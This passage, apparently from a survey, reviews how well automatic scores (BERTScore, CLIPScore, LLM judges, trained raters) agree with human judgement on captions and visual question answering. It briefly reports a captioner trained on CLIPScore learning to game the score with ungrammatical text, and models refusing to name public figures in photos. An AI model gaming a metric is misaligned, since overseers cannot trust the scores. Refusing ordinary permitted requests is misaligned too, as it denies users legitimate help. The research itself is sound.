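| Paraphrase | No | 6.6% |
| Negation | Yes | 6.6% |
| Wrong location | Yes | 5.3% |

A harmless change of layout therefore lowered the score more than a false diagnosis did. The comparison between paraphrase and negation is harder to interpret, because one sample paraphrase replaces "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion", which radiologists often treat as a different finding. The edits also changed different amounts of text, but benchmark users face the same problem, since a model can reword a whole report correctly or get one word badly wrong.

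*DEMETR* (2022) uses deliberately altered translations to measure how much each kind of error lowers a score relative to the correct translation. BERTScore's sensitivity was 0.33 to lowercasing the sentence, but only 0.067 to a wrong gender and 0.044 to a wrong number. A trivial formatting change therefore affected the score over seven times as much as a wrong number. BERTScore was more sensitive to negations (0.21) and opposites (0.15). These were the best results of any score in the original test, so competing scores partly share its weakness.

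Sometimes an error even raises the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports a sentence in which changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" increased BERTScore by 0.28%. The researchers were searching for such cases, so the example shows only that they exist.

*MedMeta* (2026) used errors made by models instead of hand edits. Six model set-ups wrote conclusions for medical reviews, once from the correct studies and once from versions with the findings negated. Average BERTScores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 for conclusions based on the correct studies and from 0.840 to 0.845 for those based on the negated versions. In four of the six set-ups, the conclusions based on negated findings scored slightly higher, although all the differences were within the margin of error.

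Adding the image to the calculation may not solve the problem. *ViLBERTScore* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) keeps BERTScore's matching step but encodes the text together with the image, so each word's vector also depends on the image. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that this score was still insensitive to captions that had the wrong gender, changed the order of objects or described an object with the wrong attributes.

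#### Wording outweighs meaning

Sentence vectors have the same weakness. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 with a version that added "very well" and 0.98 with its negation.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives evidence that encoders can represent negation at least to some extent. When Frias compared typical reversals of a sentence with typical faithful restatements, using nine encoder set-ups on two tasks, the reversal scored higher almost every time. But reversing a sentence usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully changes most of them, so this test also compares small edits with large ones.

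Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original. The two best set-ups now separated them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, so their vectors do contain information about meaning. The weaker set-ups stayed close to chance. The study used only ten pairs of each kind per task, and one researcher labelled them, so the exact values are uncertain.

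However, a benchmark can't make models use the same number of words, so in practice the difference in wording tends to dominate. Frias also tested a ready-made answer grader from the software library LlamaIndex, which accepts an answer if its sentence vector has a similarity of at least 0.8 with that of the reference. Depending on the encoder, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, and it accepted right answers at most 17.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

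### Very short answers

Most of the evidence for BERTScore comes from full sentences, but many answers in visual question answering are a single word. When the candidate and reference answers are each one word, precision, recall and F1 all equal the cosine similarity between those two words, and there are no other words to offset an unreliable value. Weighting words by rarity has no effect, because the weight of the only word cancels out.

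A one-word answer also gives the encoder very little context. "Bat" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the input doesn't include the question that would settle which. Even identical words may not match perfectly, because their vectors depend on context. If the reference is "dog" and the model answers "The animal on the sofa is a dog", the two occurrences of "dog" get different vectors, and the other words in the answer lower precision further.

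Encoders add special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. These markers have little influence on the score of a long sentence, but in a one-word answer they outnumber the word. If a program includes both markers in the average and each has a similarity of 0.98, a wrong word with a similarity of 0.60 produces a score of 0.85. A program can leave the markers out of the average, but they still affect the word's vector. In the published formula for ViLBERTScore, the opening marker can also be a word's best match.

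The choice of encoder and layer also affects BERTScore. An encoder processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of vectors. For each encoder, Zhang and colleagues picked the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings of translated sentences. They chose layer 17 of 24 for the large version of RoBERTa and layer 7 of 24 for XLNet, another encoder. Agreement dropped sharply in the final layers. The best layer for whole sentences may not be the best for single words. *RECOM* used layer 12 of RoBERTa, so its raw scores aren't directly comparable with those from the recommended setting.

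Changing the encoder can have a large effect even if the formula stays the same. When Lee and colleagues replaced their encoder with a version trained further on 12 image-and-text tasks, the Kendall correlation with human ratings on Composite, a set of rated captions, rose from 0.420 to 0.514. Papers that report BERTScore without naming the encoder, the layer and the use of rescaling leave out details that can change the result.

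Rescaling is also less meaningful for short answers. Zhang and colleagues calculated the baseline from pairs of random sentences, but the average similarity between unrelated single words may be quite different. If it is, a rescaled score of 0 no longer represents the average for unrelated answers.

### Relevant answers and better models in RECOM

Krishnappa and colleagues asked whether a score can be used both to identify answers that fit the question and to tell a better model from a worse one. They collected 15,000 questions posted on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025, together with the replies. Five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. After the researchers removed every question that any model refused to answer, 11,528 remained, with a median of 14 replies each.

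For the first job, they compared each answer's score with its score against replies to a different question. For the second, they looked for the largest difference between any two models. They measured both with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Score | Right question against wrong question | Largest difference between models | The same, after allowing for length |
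|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-vector similarity | about 2 | under 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Sentence vectors were therefore very good at recognising a relevant answer but gave all five models almost the same average, between 28.6% and 29.2%. BERTScore precision gave the models different scores, but ranked them almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. Qwen2.5 averaged 11.9 words and came first, while Llama 3.1 averaged 32.8 and came last. When the researchers removed the part of the score predictable from answer length, the difference between the models almost disappeared. BERTScore's F1 showed the same pattern, falling from 0.53 to 0.11.

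Krishnappa and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the encoders' training, which pulls all sentences on a topic together. In their account, this makes irrelevant answers easy to spot but different relevant answers hard to tell apart. They did not test this directly. The five models are similar in size, so a simpler explanation may be that they are about equally good. Three language-model judges also rated their answers similarly on how well they reflected the replies. Without human ratings of quality, the study can't show whether the scores missed a real difference between the models. The adjustment for length has a similar limitation, because it would also remove any real advantage of shorter answers.

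The effect of length should carry over to questions about images, and may well be stronger there. Reddit replies average 19 words, within the range of the models' answers, whereas the references in GQA average about one word. If a model answers in a full sentence, many of its words will have no good match in the reference, and its BERTScore precision will be lower even if the answer is right.

The good result for sentence vectors is less likely to carry over to visual question answering. Most of the Reddit questions ask for opinions and have no single right answer, so the study tested whether an answer was on topic. A reply about breakfast cereal is easy to tell from one about video games. When a visual question asks for the colour of a car, "red" and "blue" are both on topic, and the score has to separate them.

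## Agreement with human judgement on answers about images

Mañas and colleagues collected human verdicts on about 22,100 answers to questions about images to test how well automatic scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The questions came from VQAv2, OK-VQA and VG-QA, a set of questions about everyday photographs with only one reference answer each. Four models produced the answers. Two were general-purpose systems, BLIP-2 and PromptCap. PromptCap describes the image in words and passes the description to GPT-3. The other two were copies of BLIP, an older model, one trained on VQAv2 and the other on VG-QA. Each copy answered only questions from benchmarks it had not trained on.

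Five raters judged each answer without seeing the references. The automatic scores used the references but not the image. The study compared six existing scores with LAVE, a language-model judge that Mañas and colleagues designed. LAVE's prompt contains the question, the references, the candidate answer and eight worked examples. The language model writes a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 3, which LAVE converts to 0, 0.5 or 1.

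The table shows Spearman correlations with the human verdicts. Soft VQA accuracy is VQA accuracy with partial credit based on edit distance. The judge in the last row is GPT-3.5.

| Score | All answers | BLIP-2 on VQAv2 | BLIP-2 on VG-QA | Trained BLIP on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Soft VQA accuracy | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| METEOR | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
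| CIDEr | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| LAVE judge | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The judge agreed best with people overall, but its correlation with their judgements was only 0.05 higher than that of CIDEr or soft VQA accuracy. With the smaller open models Flan-T5 and Vicuna as judges, the overall correlations were 0.65 and 0.64, hardly better than those of the older scores.

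CIDEr agrees surprisingly well with human judgement, even though it gives a perfect one-word answer only a quarter of the maximum score. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so these low values don't reduce it when nearly all the answers are short. CIDEr also averages over the references, so a model's answer scores higher if several annotators gave the same one, much as it does under VQA accuracy.

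BERTScore came last in every column. Mañas and colleagues suggest that this is because it was meant for full sentences. Its overall correlation of 0.31 is also well below 0.44, its average over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The overall figure appears to pool all the answers, which puts BERTScore at a disadvantage because it scores each answer by its best match among the references. An answer with ten references therefore tends to score higher than an equally good answer with one, so a right answer from VG-QA can rank below a wrong one from VQAv2. But pooling doesn't explain the correlation of 0.12 on VG-QA alone, where every question has one reference.

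Scores that agree only modestly with human judgement on individual answers can still rank models sensibly. On OK-VQA, VQA accuracy and the judge ranked the four models in the same order, although the judge's scores for BLIP-2 and PromptCap were closer together.

### Right answers that VQA accuracy rejects

At least four of the five raters accepted 3,601 answers (16%) with a VQA accuracy below 0.5. Only 379 answers (1.7%) showed the opposite error, scoring above 0.5 although at most one rater accepted them. Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 of the apparent false rejections by cause. The percentages for the causes add up to more than 100, presumably because some answers had several causes.

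| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34% | sticks that are for "balance" or for "pushing" |
| More or less detail than the reference | 28% | "on the right" and "right" |
| Synonyms | 21% | "field" and "plains" |
| Vague question or answer | 18% | "many" as the number of sheep |
| Mistake by the raters | 8% | – |
| Different form of the same words | 6% | "rectangular" and "rectangle" |
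| Broader or narrower term | 5% | "playing wii" and "playing video games" |
| Model answered "unknown" | 4% | – |
| Unclear which object the question meant | 2% | a picture with several signs |

A score that compares meanings could in principle fix the cases involving synonyms and word forms, which are about a quarter of the total. It is much less likely to fix the largest group, because "balance" and "pushing" don't mean the same thing. Both answers are right only because the sticks serve both purposes, which a grader has to know from the image or from general knowledge.

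For most answers, however, the references are enough to grade without the image. In a separate check of 100 answers, Mañas and colleagues needed the image to grade 12 and found it helpful for another 11. Adding an image description to the Flan-T5 judge's prompt also barely raised its correlation on a development set, from 0.667 to 0.669.

### References and the share of wrong answers

For BLIP-2's answers, every score agreed less with people on VG-QA, which has one reference answer per question, than on VQAv2, which has ten. The questions differ too, so the number of references may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains why the judge's lead was larger on VG-QA. With one reference, strict matching rejects more correct answers, and a language model can recognise some of them by comparing meanings. Partial credit also helps, as soft VQA accuracy beat ordinary VQA accuracy by 0.09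 on VG-QA but by only 0.02 on VQAv2.

For the two trained copies of BLIP on VQAv2 and OK-VQA, however, CIDEr and VQA accuracy agreed with people slightly better than the GPT-3.5 judge did. Mañas and colleagues point out that these models made more mistakes. The BLIP answers had an average human score of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. String matching is good at rejecting wrong answers, whereas the judge accepted some, such as "sink" for "What is this kind of sink called?"

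The share of right answers alone can produce this pattern, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a strict rule accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows how each would correlate with the true verdicts.

| Share of answers that are right | Strict rule | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
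| 53% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The judge agrees with people much more than the strict string rule does when three-quarters of the answers are right, equally when about half are, and much less when few are, even though neither grader has changed. A correlation measured on weak models may therefore not hold for strong ones. As models improve on a benchmark, strict string rules should agree less with people, unless the models also learn to answer in the annotators' words.

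The scores also agree with human judgement more closely on yes/no questions, which made up 12.6% of the study, than on other questions. VQA accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 on yes/no questions and 0.57 on all others. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.66 for the GPT-3.5 judge, and 0.76 and 0.29 for BERTScore. A benchmark with many yes/no questions will therefore make all these scores look more reliable than they are on open questions.

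The judge probably lost its lead on yes/no questions because 38% of them had both "yes" and "no" among the reference answers, which made its ratings less consistent. It could also accept a plausible answer of the wrong kind, such as "tile" for "Is the floor made of wood?", which human raters mark wrong. Telling the judge in the prompt that only "yes" or "no" could be correct helped slightly.

### Short answers and long ones

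Most answers in the LAVE study were short. Ging and colleagues measured the effect of length on VQAv2 by comparing BLIP-2's short answers with LLaVA's sentences. They included "Contains", a simple rule that accepts any answer that includes the reference. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings.

| Score | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
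| Contains | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| CIDEr | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| BLEURT | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 judge with ten examples | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Exact match rejected all of LLaVA's answers, so its correlation with human judgement is undefined, although the paper reports it as zero. On the full VQAv2 validation set, LLaVA scored 0% by exact match and 55.7% by Contains, while BLIP-2 scored 63.1% and 64.8%. BLIP-2's lead was therefore 63 points by exact match but 9 by Contains.

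Contains also agreed with people better than any of the embedding-based scores or the three scores trained on human ratings (BLEURT, BEM and LERC). The best of these, LERC, had a correlation of 0.83 on the combined answers. Contains works well here because the references are so short that extra words rarely matter. Like recall, it gives full credit to a list of guesses that includes the right one. Ging and colleagues warn that Contains could agree less with people if developers tune their models to score higher on it.

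At the other extreme, BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.02. It relies on matching runs of four words, and a one-word reference doesn't contain any.

The correlations for GPT-4 and Contains on the combined answers are far higher than any score's overall figure in the LAVE study, but the raters had different tasks. Ging and colleagues' raters compared each answer with the reference, as the scores do, while the LAVE raters judged it from the image. On BLIP-2's answers to VQAv2 questions, METEOR's correlation was 0.90 with the reference-based ratings and 0.65 in the LAVE study, and CIDEr's was 0.84 and 0.70. BERTScore's correlation was lower with the reference-based ratings, at 0.36 compared with 0.51. The two studies also used different kinds of correlation and selected their questions differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

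Comparing two models can't fully separate the effect of length from other differences. Ji, Si and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Towards Flexible Evaluation for Generative Visual Question Answering* by rewriting the same answer in several ways. They collected answers from five models on four benchmarks, left out those identical to the reference, and had three people rate each remaining answer's similarity to the reference from 0 to 10 (Krippendorff's alpha 0.71). They then used ChatGPT and templates to turn short answers into sentences, such as "elephants" into "The animals are elephants". Other edits replaced the reference with a synonym or changed its grammatical form. After a manual check, the dataset had 3,592 items.

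A good score should hardly change when only the wording does. Ji and colleagues measure this as

$$\text{consistency} = \log \frac{1}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \operatorname{var}(o_{j1}, o_{j2}, o_{j3})},$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $o_{j1}$, $o_{j2}$ and $o_{j3}$ are the scores for the original item $j$, the version with a full-sentence answer and the version with an altered reference. Higher values are better. However, the measure also rewards scores that vary little for any reason. Halving the spread of a score divides the variances by four and raises consistency by $\log 4$, without making the score any better at telling right from wrong. Unscaled BERTScore, whose values cluster in a narrow range, would benefit from this. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside the second measure, alignment, which is the Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

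In this test, Ji and colleagues found that BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and existing embedding models all performed poorly. They attribute this partly to length, because about 98% of VQAv2 answers are shorter than three words, while sentences in one standard similarity dataset average 12.5 words. Their own score attaches the question to both the answer and the reference before comparing vectors, which gives the encoder some context for ambiguous words. They also trained the encoder further to ignore differences in length and form. Their score beat all the existing ones they tested, including ChatGPT as a judge. Since the raters judged similarity to the reference, the result doesn't show how well the new score identifies correct answers that the reference leaves out.

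### Names, languages and five models

The LAVE study and the comparison of BLIP-2 with LLaVA used questions in English. Libovický and colleagues tested scores on questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, each in the local language and in English, for six settings in total. Native speakers marked the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both raters accepted it. The table shows correlations averaged over the six settings, using Spearman correlations at the system level and point-biserial correlations at the answer level. The paper gives no answer-level results for BLEU or BERTScore.

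| Score | System level, text questions | System level, image questions | Answer level, text questions | Answer level, image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0.67 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | −0.27 | – | – |
| BLEURT | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judge | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| M-Prometheus judge | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

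chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so a name with a different grammatical ending still gets partial credit. This helps in Slavic languages, where the endings of names change with their role in the sentence. Both judges compared the model's answer with the reference and didn't use the image.

Libovický and colleagues think the overlap scores agreed well with human judgement on text questions because many answers are names, such as "Khreshchatyk" for Kyiv's main street. Token-F1 also works best on short names. But the image questions are full of names too, and agreement was lower there, so names can't be the whole explanation.

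The negative correlation for BERTScore means that, on average, it ranked better models lower. In English, the correlation was −0.70 for image questions about Czechia and −0.50 for those about Slovakia and Ukraine. In the local languages, it was −0.10 for Czech and Slovak and 0.30 for Ukrainian. On the English questions about Czechia, raters accepted 13.3% of the answers from Llama 4 Scout, the best model, but its average BERTScore, −0.077, was the lowest. Idefics had the highest average, 0.137, but raters accepted only 3.1% of its answers.

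Refusals could be one cause. Models often refused to name people in the Czech and Slovak pictures, even public figures. If the reference names a singer, a refusal and another singer's name are both wrong, but the name is probably more similar to the reference. A weak model that always guesses could therefore get a higher BERTScore than a better model that sometimes declines to answer. Differences in answer length could have a similar effect.

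These rankings include only five models, so they are weak evidence that BERTScore systematically reverses the order. Of the 120 possible ways to rank five models, 27 would give a Spearman correlation of −0.5 or lower by chance. Averaging over six settings helps less than it seems to, because the same five models appear in all of them. The rankings better support the weaker conclusion that BERTScore did not rank these models reliably, even though their accuracy differed a lot. Maya got at most 4.4% of the answers right in any setting, while Llama 4 Scout got up to 29.9%.

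The same caution applies to the Llama judge's perfect correlation, but its answer-level correlation of 0.81 is stronger evidence because it is based on many individual answers. Most of the image answers were wrong, which would put a lenient judge at a disadvantage. The Llama judge was fairly strict and wrongly accepted no more than about 4% of the answers in any setting.

For text questions about Ukraine, the paper prints the same automatic scores as for Czechia, apparently by mistake, and the system-level correlations match those repeated scores. Another table lists the Llama judge's actual results for Ukraine, which rank the five models in the same order as the raters did. Using those results would raise the judge's average for text questions from 0.95 to 1.00. The image results do not have this problem.

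Language had a large effect on ROUGE-L. On text questions, its answer-level correlation was 0.66 in Czech but 0.15 in Ukrainian, where chrF's was 0.63. On image questions in Ukrainian, no model's average ROUGE-L was above 0.03. One possible cause is a widely used ROUGE program that deletes every character except basic Latin letters and digits. It would leave almost nothing to compare in Ukrainian, which uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

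### Long answers about medical images

Names and one-word answers are an easy case for scores based on overlap. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested scores on much longer answers to patients' questions about photographs of skin problems (DermaVQA) and wounds (WoundcareVQA). Doctors had written several reference answers to each question. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat answered the same questions, and two doctors rated each of the models' English answers 0, 0.5 or 1 for overall quality. These two doctors could see the reference answers but were free to disagree with them.

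Each correlation in the table is the average of Spearman's, Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients. To calculate pairwise accuracy, Yim and colleagues compared the models two at a time and checked whether the score gave the same result as the raters (a win, a loss or a tie). BERTScore and BLEURT are averages over the references.

| Score | Skin, correlation | Skin, pairwise accuracy | Wounds, correlation | Wounds, pairwise accuracy |
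|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 46% | 0.10 | 39% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 49% | 0.15 | 44% |
| BERTScore | 0.35 | 57% | 0.20 | 46% |
| BLEURT | 0.38 | 54% | 0.20 | 43% |
| Prometheus 2 judge | 0.14 | 55% | 0.20 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 judge | 0.34 | 59% | 0.40 | 60% |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.38 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 0.41 | 62% | 0.37 | 64% |

BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was close to that of the three large judges on skin questions, but only about half of theirs on wound questions. With 300 rated answers about skin and 279 about wounds, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance, but the gap on wounds is much larger.

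None of these studies tested Token-F1 under that name, but ROUGE-1, which measures shared single words, is almost the same calculation. ROUGE-1's correlations of 0.06 and 0.10 are the lowest in the table. Long answers from doctors and models share many common words whether or not the advice is right, and two good answers can recommend different things. This fits NeuroQA's results, where Token-F1 was close to zero on questions with long reference answers.

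Pairwise accuracy may favour the judges. The doctors used only three ratings, so they must often have rated two answers the same. The judges' prompts used the same three-point scale, so ties arise naturally there too. For scores such as BERTScore, Yim and colleagues counted a difference of less than 0.05 as a tie, and that cut-off may not suit every score. On the Chinese skin questions, BERTScore and the GPT-4o judge had similar correlations (0.34 and 0.38), but their pairwise accuracies were 27% and 54%.

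BERTScore did relatively well on the Chinese skin questions, and Yim and colleagues suggest that the shorter answers helped. But on the Chinese wound questions its correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the GPT-4o judge. The difference between skin and wound questions therefore appears in both languages. The effect of language is hard to isolate because the rating criteria differed. A single person with medical training rated the Chinese answers on whether they were consistent with the references, while the English ratings allowed for good answers that differed from the references.

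More references did not always improve the judges' agreement with humans. On wound questions, the correlation for the GPT-4o judge rose from 0.32 with one reference to 0.38 with three. On skin questions, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38, possibly because the doctors' answers varied so much. Without references, the judge had only the question and the photographs, and its correlations were 0.24 on wounds and 0.18 on skin.

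In a final test on the wound questions, Yim and colleagues scored one doctor's answer against the other two doctors' answers, and GPT-4o's answer against all three. The table shows the English results.

| Score | Doctor's answer | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 |

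The experts clearly preferred the doctors' answers, but all four automatic scores were at least slightly higher for GPT-4o's. The disagreement was greater in Chinese, where the experts gave the doctors 0.975 and GPT-4o 0.661, while the ROUGE-L scores were 0.225 and 0.496 respectively. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the doctors, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match instead of two, and GPT-4o was also judging its own work. Yet BERTScore, which doesn't use GPT-4o as a judge, was still practically equal for the two sets of answers.

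## Scores that compare the text with the image

Reference-based scores can reject a correct answer that no annotator gave, as VQA accuracy often did in the LAVE study. Caption scoring has the same problem. Kan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MSD-Score* that captioning benchmarks have only a few references per image, covering a small part of what it shows, while recent models write much fuller descriptions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) note in *CLIPScore* that references are expensive to collect and that people can judge a caption without them by looking at the picture. Reference-free scores are likewise meant to judge a caption directly from the image.

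### CLIP and CLIPScore

Many reference-free scores use CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. In the version Hessel and colleagues used, the vectors have 512 numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. The training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it between mismatched images and captions.

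CLIPScore is this similarity on a different scale. If $v$ is the image's vector and $c$ the caption's,

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\ 0).$$

CLIPScore has a theoretical maximum of 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes. In practice, Hessel and colleagues saw similarities between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 gives scores from roughly 0 to 1.

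RefCLIPScore also uses references, if there are any. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine similarity between the caption and any reference. Suppose a caption has a similarity of 0.30 with the image and 0.85 with the closest reference. Its CLIPScore is 0.75, and its RefCLIPScore is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.85}{0.75 + 0.85} = 0.80.$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values. A caption that resembles a reference (0.90) but fits the image badly (a CLIPScore of 0.30) gets 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.60.

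CLIPScore is good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues used 32,000 COCO images from FOIL, a dataset that pairs true captions with copies in which one noun phrase is wrong, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption in 87.2% of the pairs. CIDEr was higher for the true caption in 82.5% of the pairs when it used one reference and 90.6% when it used four, so a score without references can detect these errors about as well as one with several.

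### Fitting the picture and answering the question

CLIPScore measures whether a text fits the picture. It doesn't take the question as input, so it doesn't measure whether the text answers it. Suppose a photograph shows a red car next to a white van, and the question is "What colour is the van?" The answer "The car is red" is true and describes a large part of the picture, so it could easily get a higher CLIPScore than the correct answer, "white".

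One remedy would be to turn the question and answer into a statement and compare the scores for "The van is white" and "The van is red". But the picture contains a van, something white and something red, so telling the statements apart requires matching each colour to its object, which CLIP does poorly.

Captions can also need information that isn't in the picture. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on photographs from the *New York Times*, for which people had chosen which of two machine-written captions was closer to the published one. METEOR matched their choice 93% of the time and CLIPScore 65%. In one case, CLIPScore was higher for "The dining room at Elle Decor", but people chose a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, which had organised a tour of the home, though nothing in the image shows this. The comparison favours METEOR because it also scores captions by their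 similarity to the published one.

### Length, word order and counting

CLIP's text encoder processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, so most of a 317-word caption from the CaptionQA study would have no effect on its CLIPScore.

In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) measured the effect of this limit using long captions with an error inserted after the 77th token. They also used two existing benchmarks, SugarCrepe and VALSE, which pair a correct short caption with one containing a particular kind of error. The table shows how often the correct caption scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows results for the larger version of their own score, BEiTScore.

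| Error | CLIPScore, small encoder | CLIPScore, large encoder | BEiTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 93.6% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Wrong relation between objects | 69.1% | 70.8% | 85.9% |
| Wrong number of objects | 64.2% | 62.0% | 85.7% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.2% | 61.6% | 88.6% |
| Wrong spatial relation | 60.6% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| Who does what to whom swapped | 59.8% | 62.6% | 93.9% |
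| Any error after the 77th token | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.7% |

The zeros probably mean that both captions got the same score and the test counted a tie as a failure. In the other rows, CLIPScore nearly always detects a wrong object but is not much better than guessing when the right objects appear in the wrong roles or numbers. This may be because CLIP is trained to match an image with its caption among many unrelated ones, which usually requires only recognising the objects the caption mentions.

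The most difficult test of word order is Winoground, in which two captions use the same words but describe different images. CLIPScore with the small encoder matched both captions and both images correctly in 8.5% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi, 2023) found that CLIPScore also handles negation poorly. The score depends on how many times a caption mentions the objects in the image, but hardly on sentence structure. A captioner trained to raise CLIPScore can therefore learn to write badly. In an example from *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (2024), a captioner mistook a cloth for a cake. Training on CLIPScore corrected the object but made the sentence ungrammatical. The paper's remedy is to collect faulty captions produced by such training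 and use them to train the score to reject similar ones.

A larger encoder doesn't reliably help. On Winoground, CLIPScore picked the right caption for both images in 35.5% of cases with the smaller encoder and 30.8% with the larger one. LongCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, detected 66.7% of the late errors with its small encoder and 69.2% with its large one. But on VALSE's test of whether something is present in the picture, the small encoder scored 69.1% and the large one 42.8%, which is worse than guessing. A CLIPScore is therefore hard to interpret if a paper doesn't name the encoder.

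All these tests compare two captions of the same image, which is easier than deciding whether a single caption is right. On nocaps-FOIL, which extends FOIL to less common objects, CLIPScore with the small encoder was higher for the right caption than for the one with a wrong object in 87.5% of pairs. When Gomes and colleagues pooled the captions of all the images, the AUROC was only 0.74. This means that a right caption of one image scores below a wrong caption of another about a quarter of the time, so any fixed pass mark would misclassify many captions.

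### Scores trained on human ratings

Cosine similarity is a fixed formula, so it can't penalize one kind of difference more than another. Several later scores are trained on human ratings to reflect which differences matter.

Polos (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) scores a candidate caption using both the image and the reference captions. It compares the candidate with the image through CLIP, and with each reference through both CLIP and a version of RoBERTa trained to compare sentences. A small neural network receives the two vectors from each comparison, along with their element-wise differences and products, and turns these into a score between 0 and 1. Polos keeps the highest score over the references. Wada and colleagues trained it to predict 131,020 ratings that 550 people gave to captions from ten models.

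They kept the references partly because CLIPScore had done worse than CIDEr at detecting wrong objects in FOIL. In Hessel and colleagues' figures, CLIPScore does worse when CIDEr has four references per image, but not when it has one.

*EXPERT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores captions without reference captions. It uses LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, trained to rate captions and explain its ratings. The training data combined human ratings with about 42,000 explanations written by GPT-4o, each covering fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. For each of the first two decimal places of the score, EXPERT averages the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, rather than using only the number the model writes. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% for the first decimal place, and is certain of 0 for the second, the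 score is 0.74.

EXPERT's explanation can't affect its score, because the model writes it after the score. The explanation can still help a user find mistakes. For the unfinished caption "A baby laying on a bed with a blue", the explanation mentions that the sentence breaks off, but the score was still 0.43, compared with a human rating of 0.20.

RIGEL, by Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *RIGEL*, changes how the language model produces its rating. Such models choose their next word from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, but a rating from 1 to 5 needs only five. Koyama and colleagues argue that the others add noise, and they replace the model's output layer in two steps:

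1. They freeze the language model and train a small new layer with only five outputs to reproduce the probabilities that the model already gives to the ratings 1 to 5. The penalty grows with distance, so confusing 5 with 1 costs more than confusing 5 with 4.
2. They freeze the new layer and train the language model on human ratings.

The final score is the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to between 0 and 1. RIGEL works for images and videos, with or without references. Keeping the original output layer lowered the Kendall correlations on three image benchmarks by only 0.005 to 0.013, so most of RIGEL's agreement with people seems to come from the human ratings.

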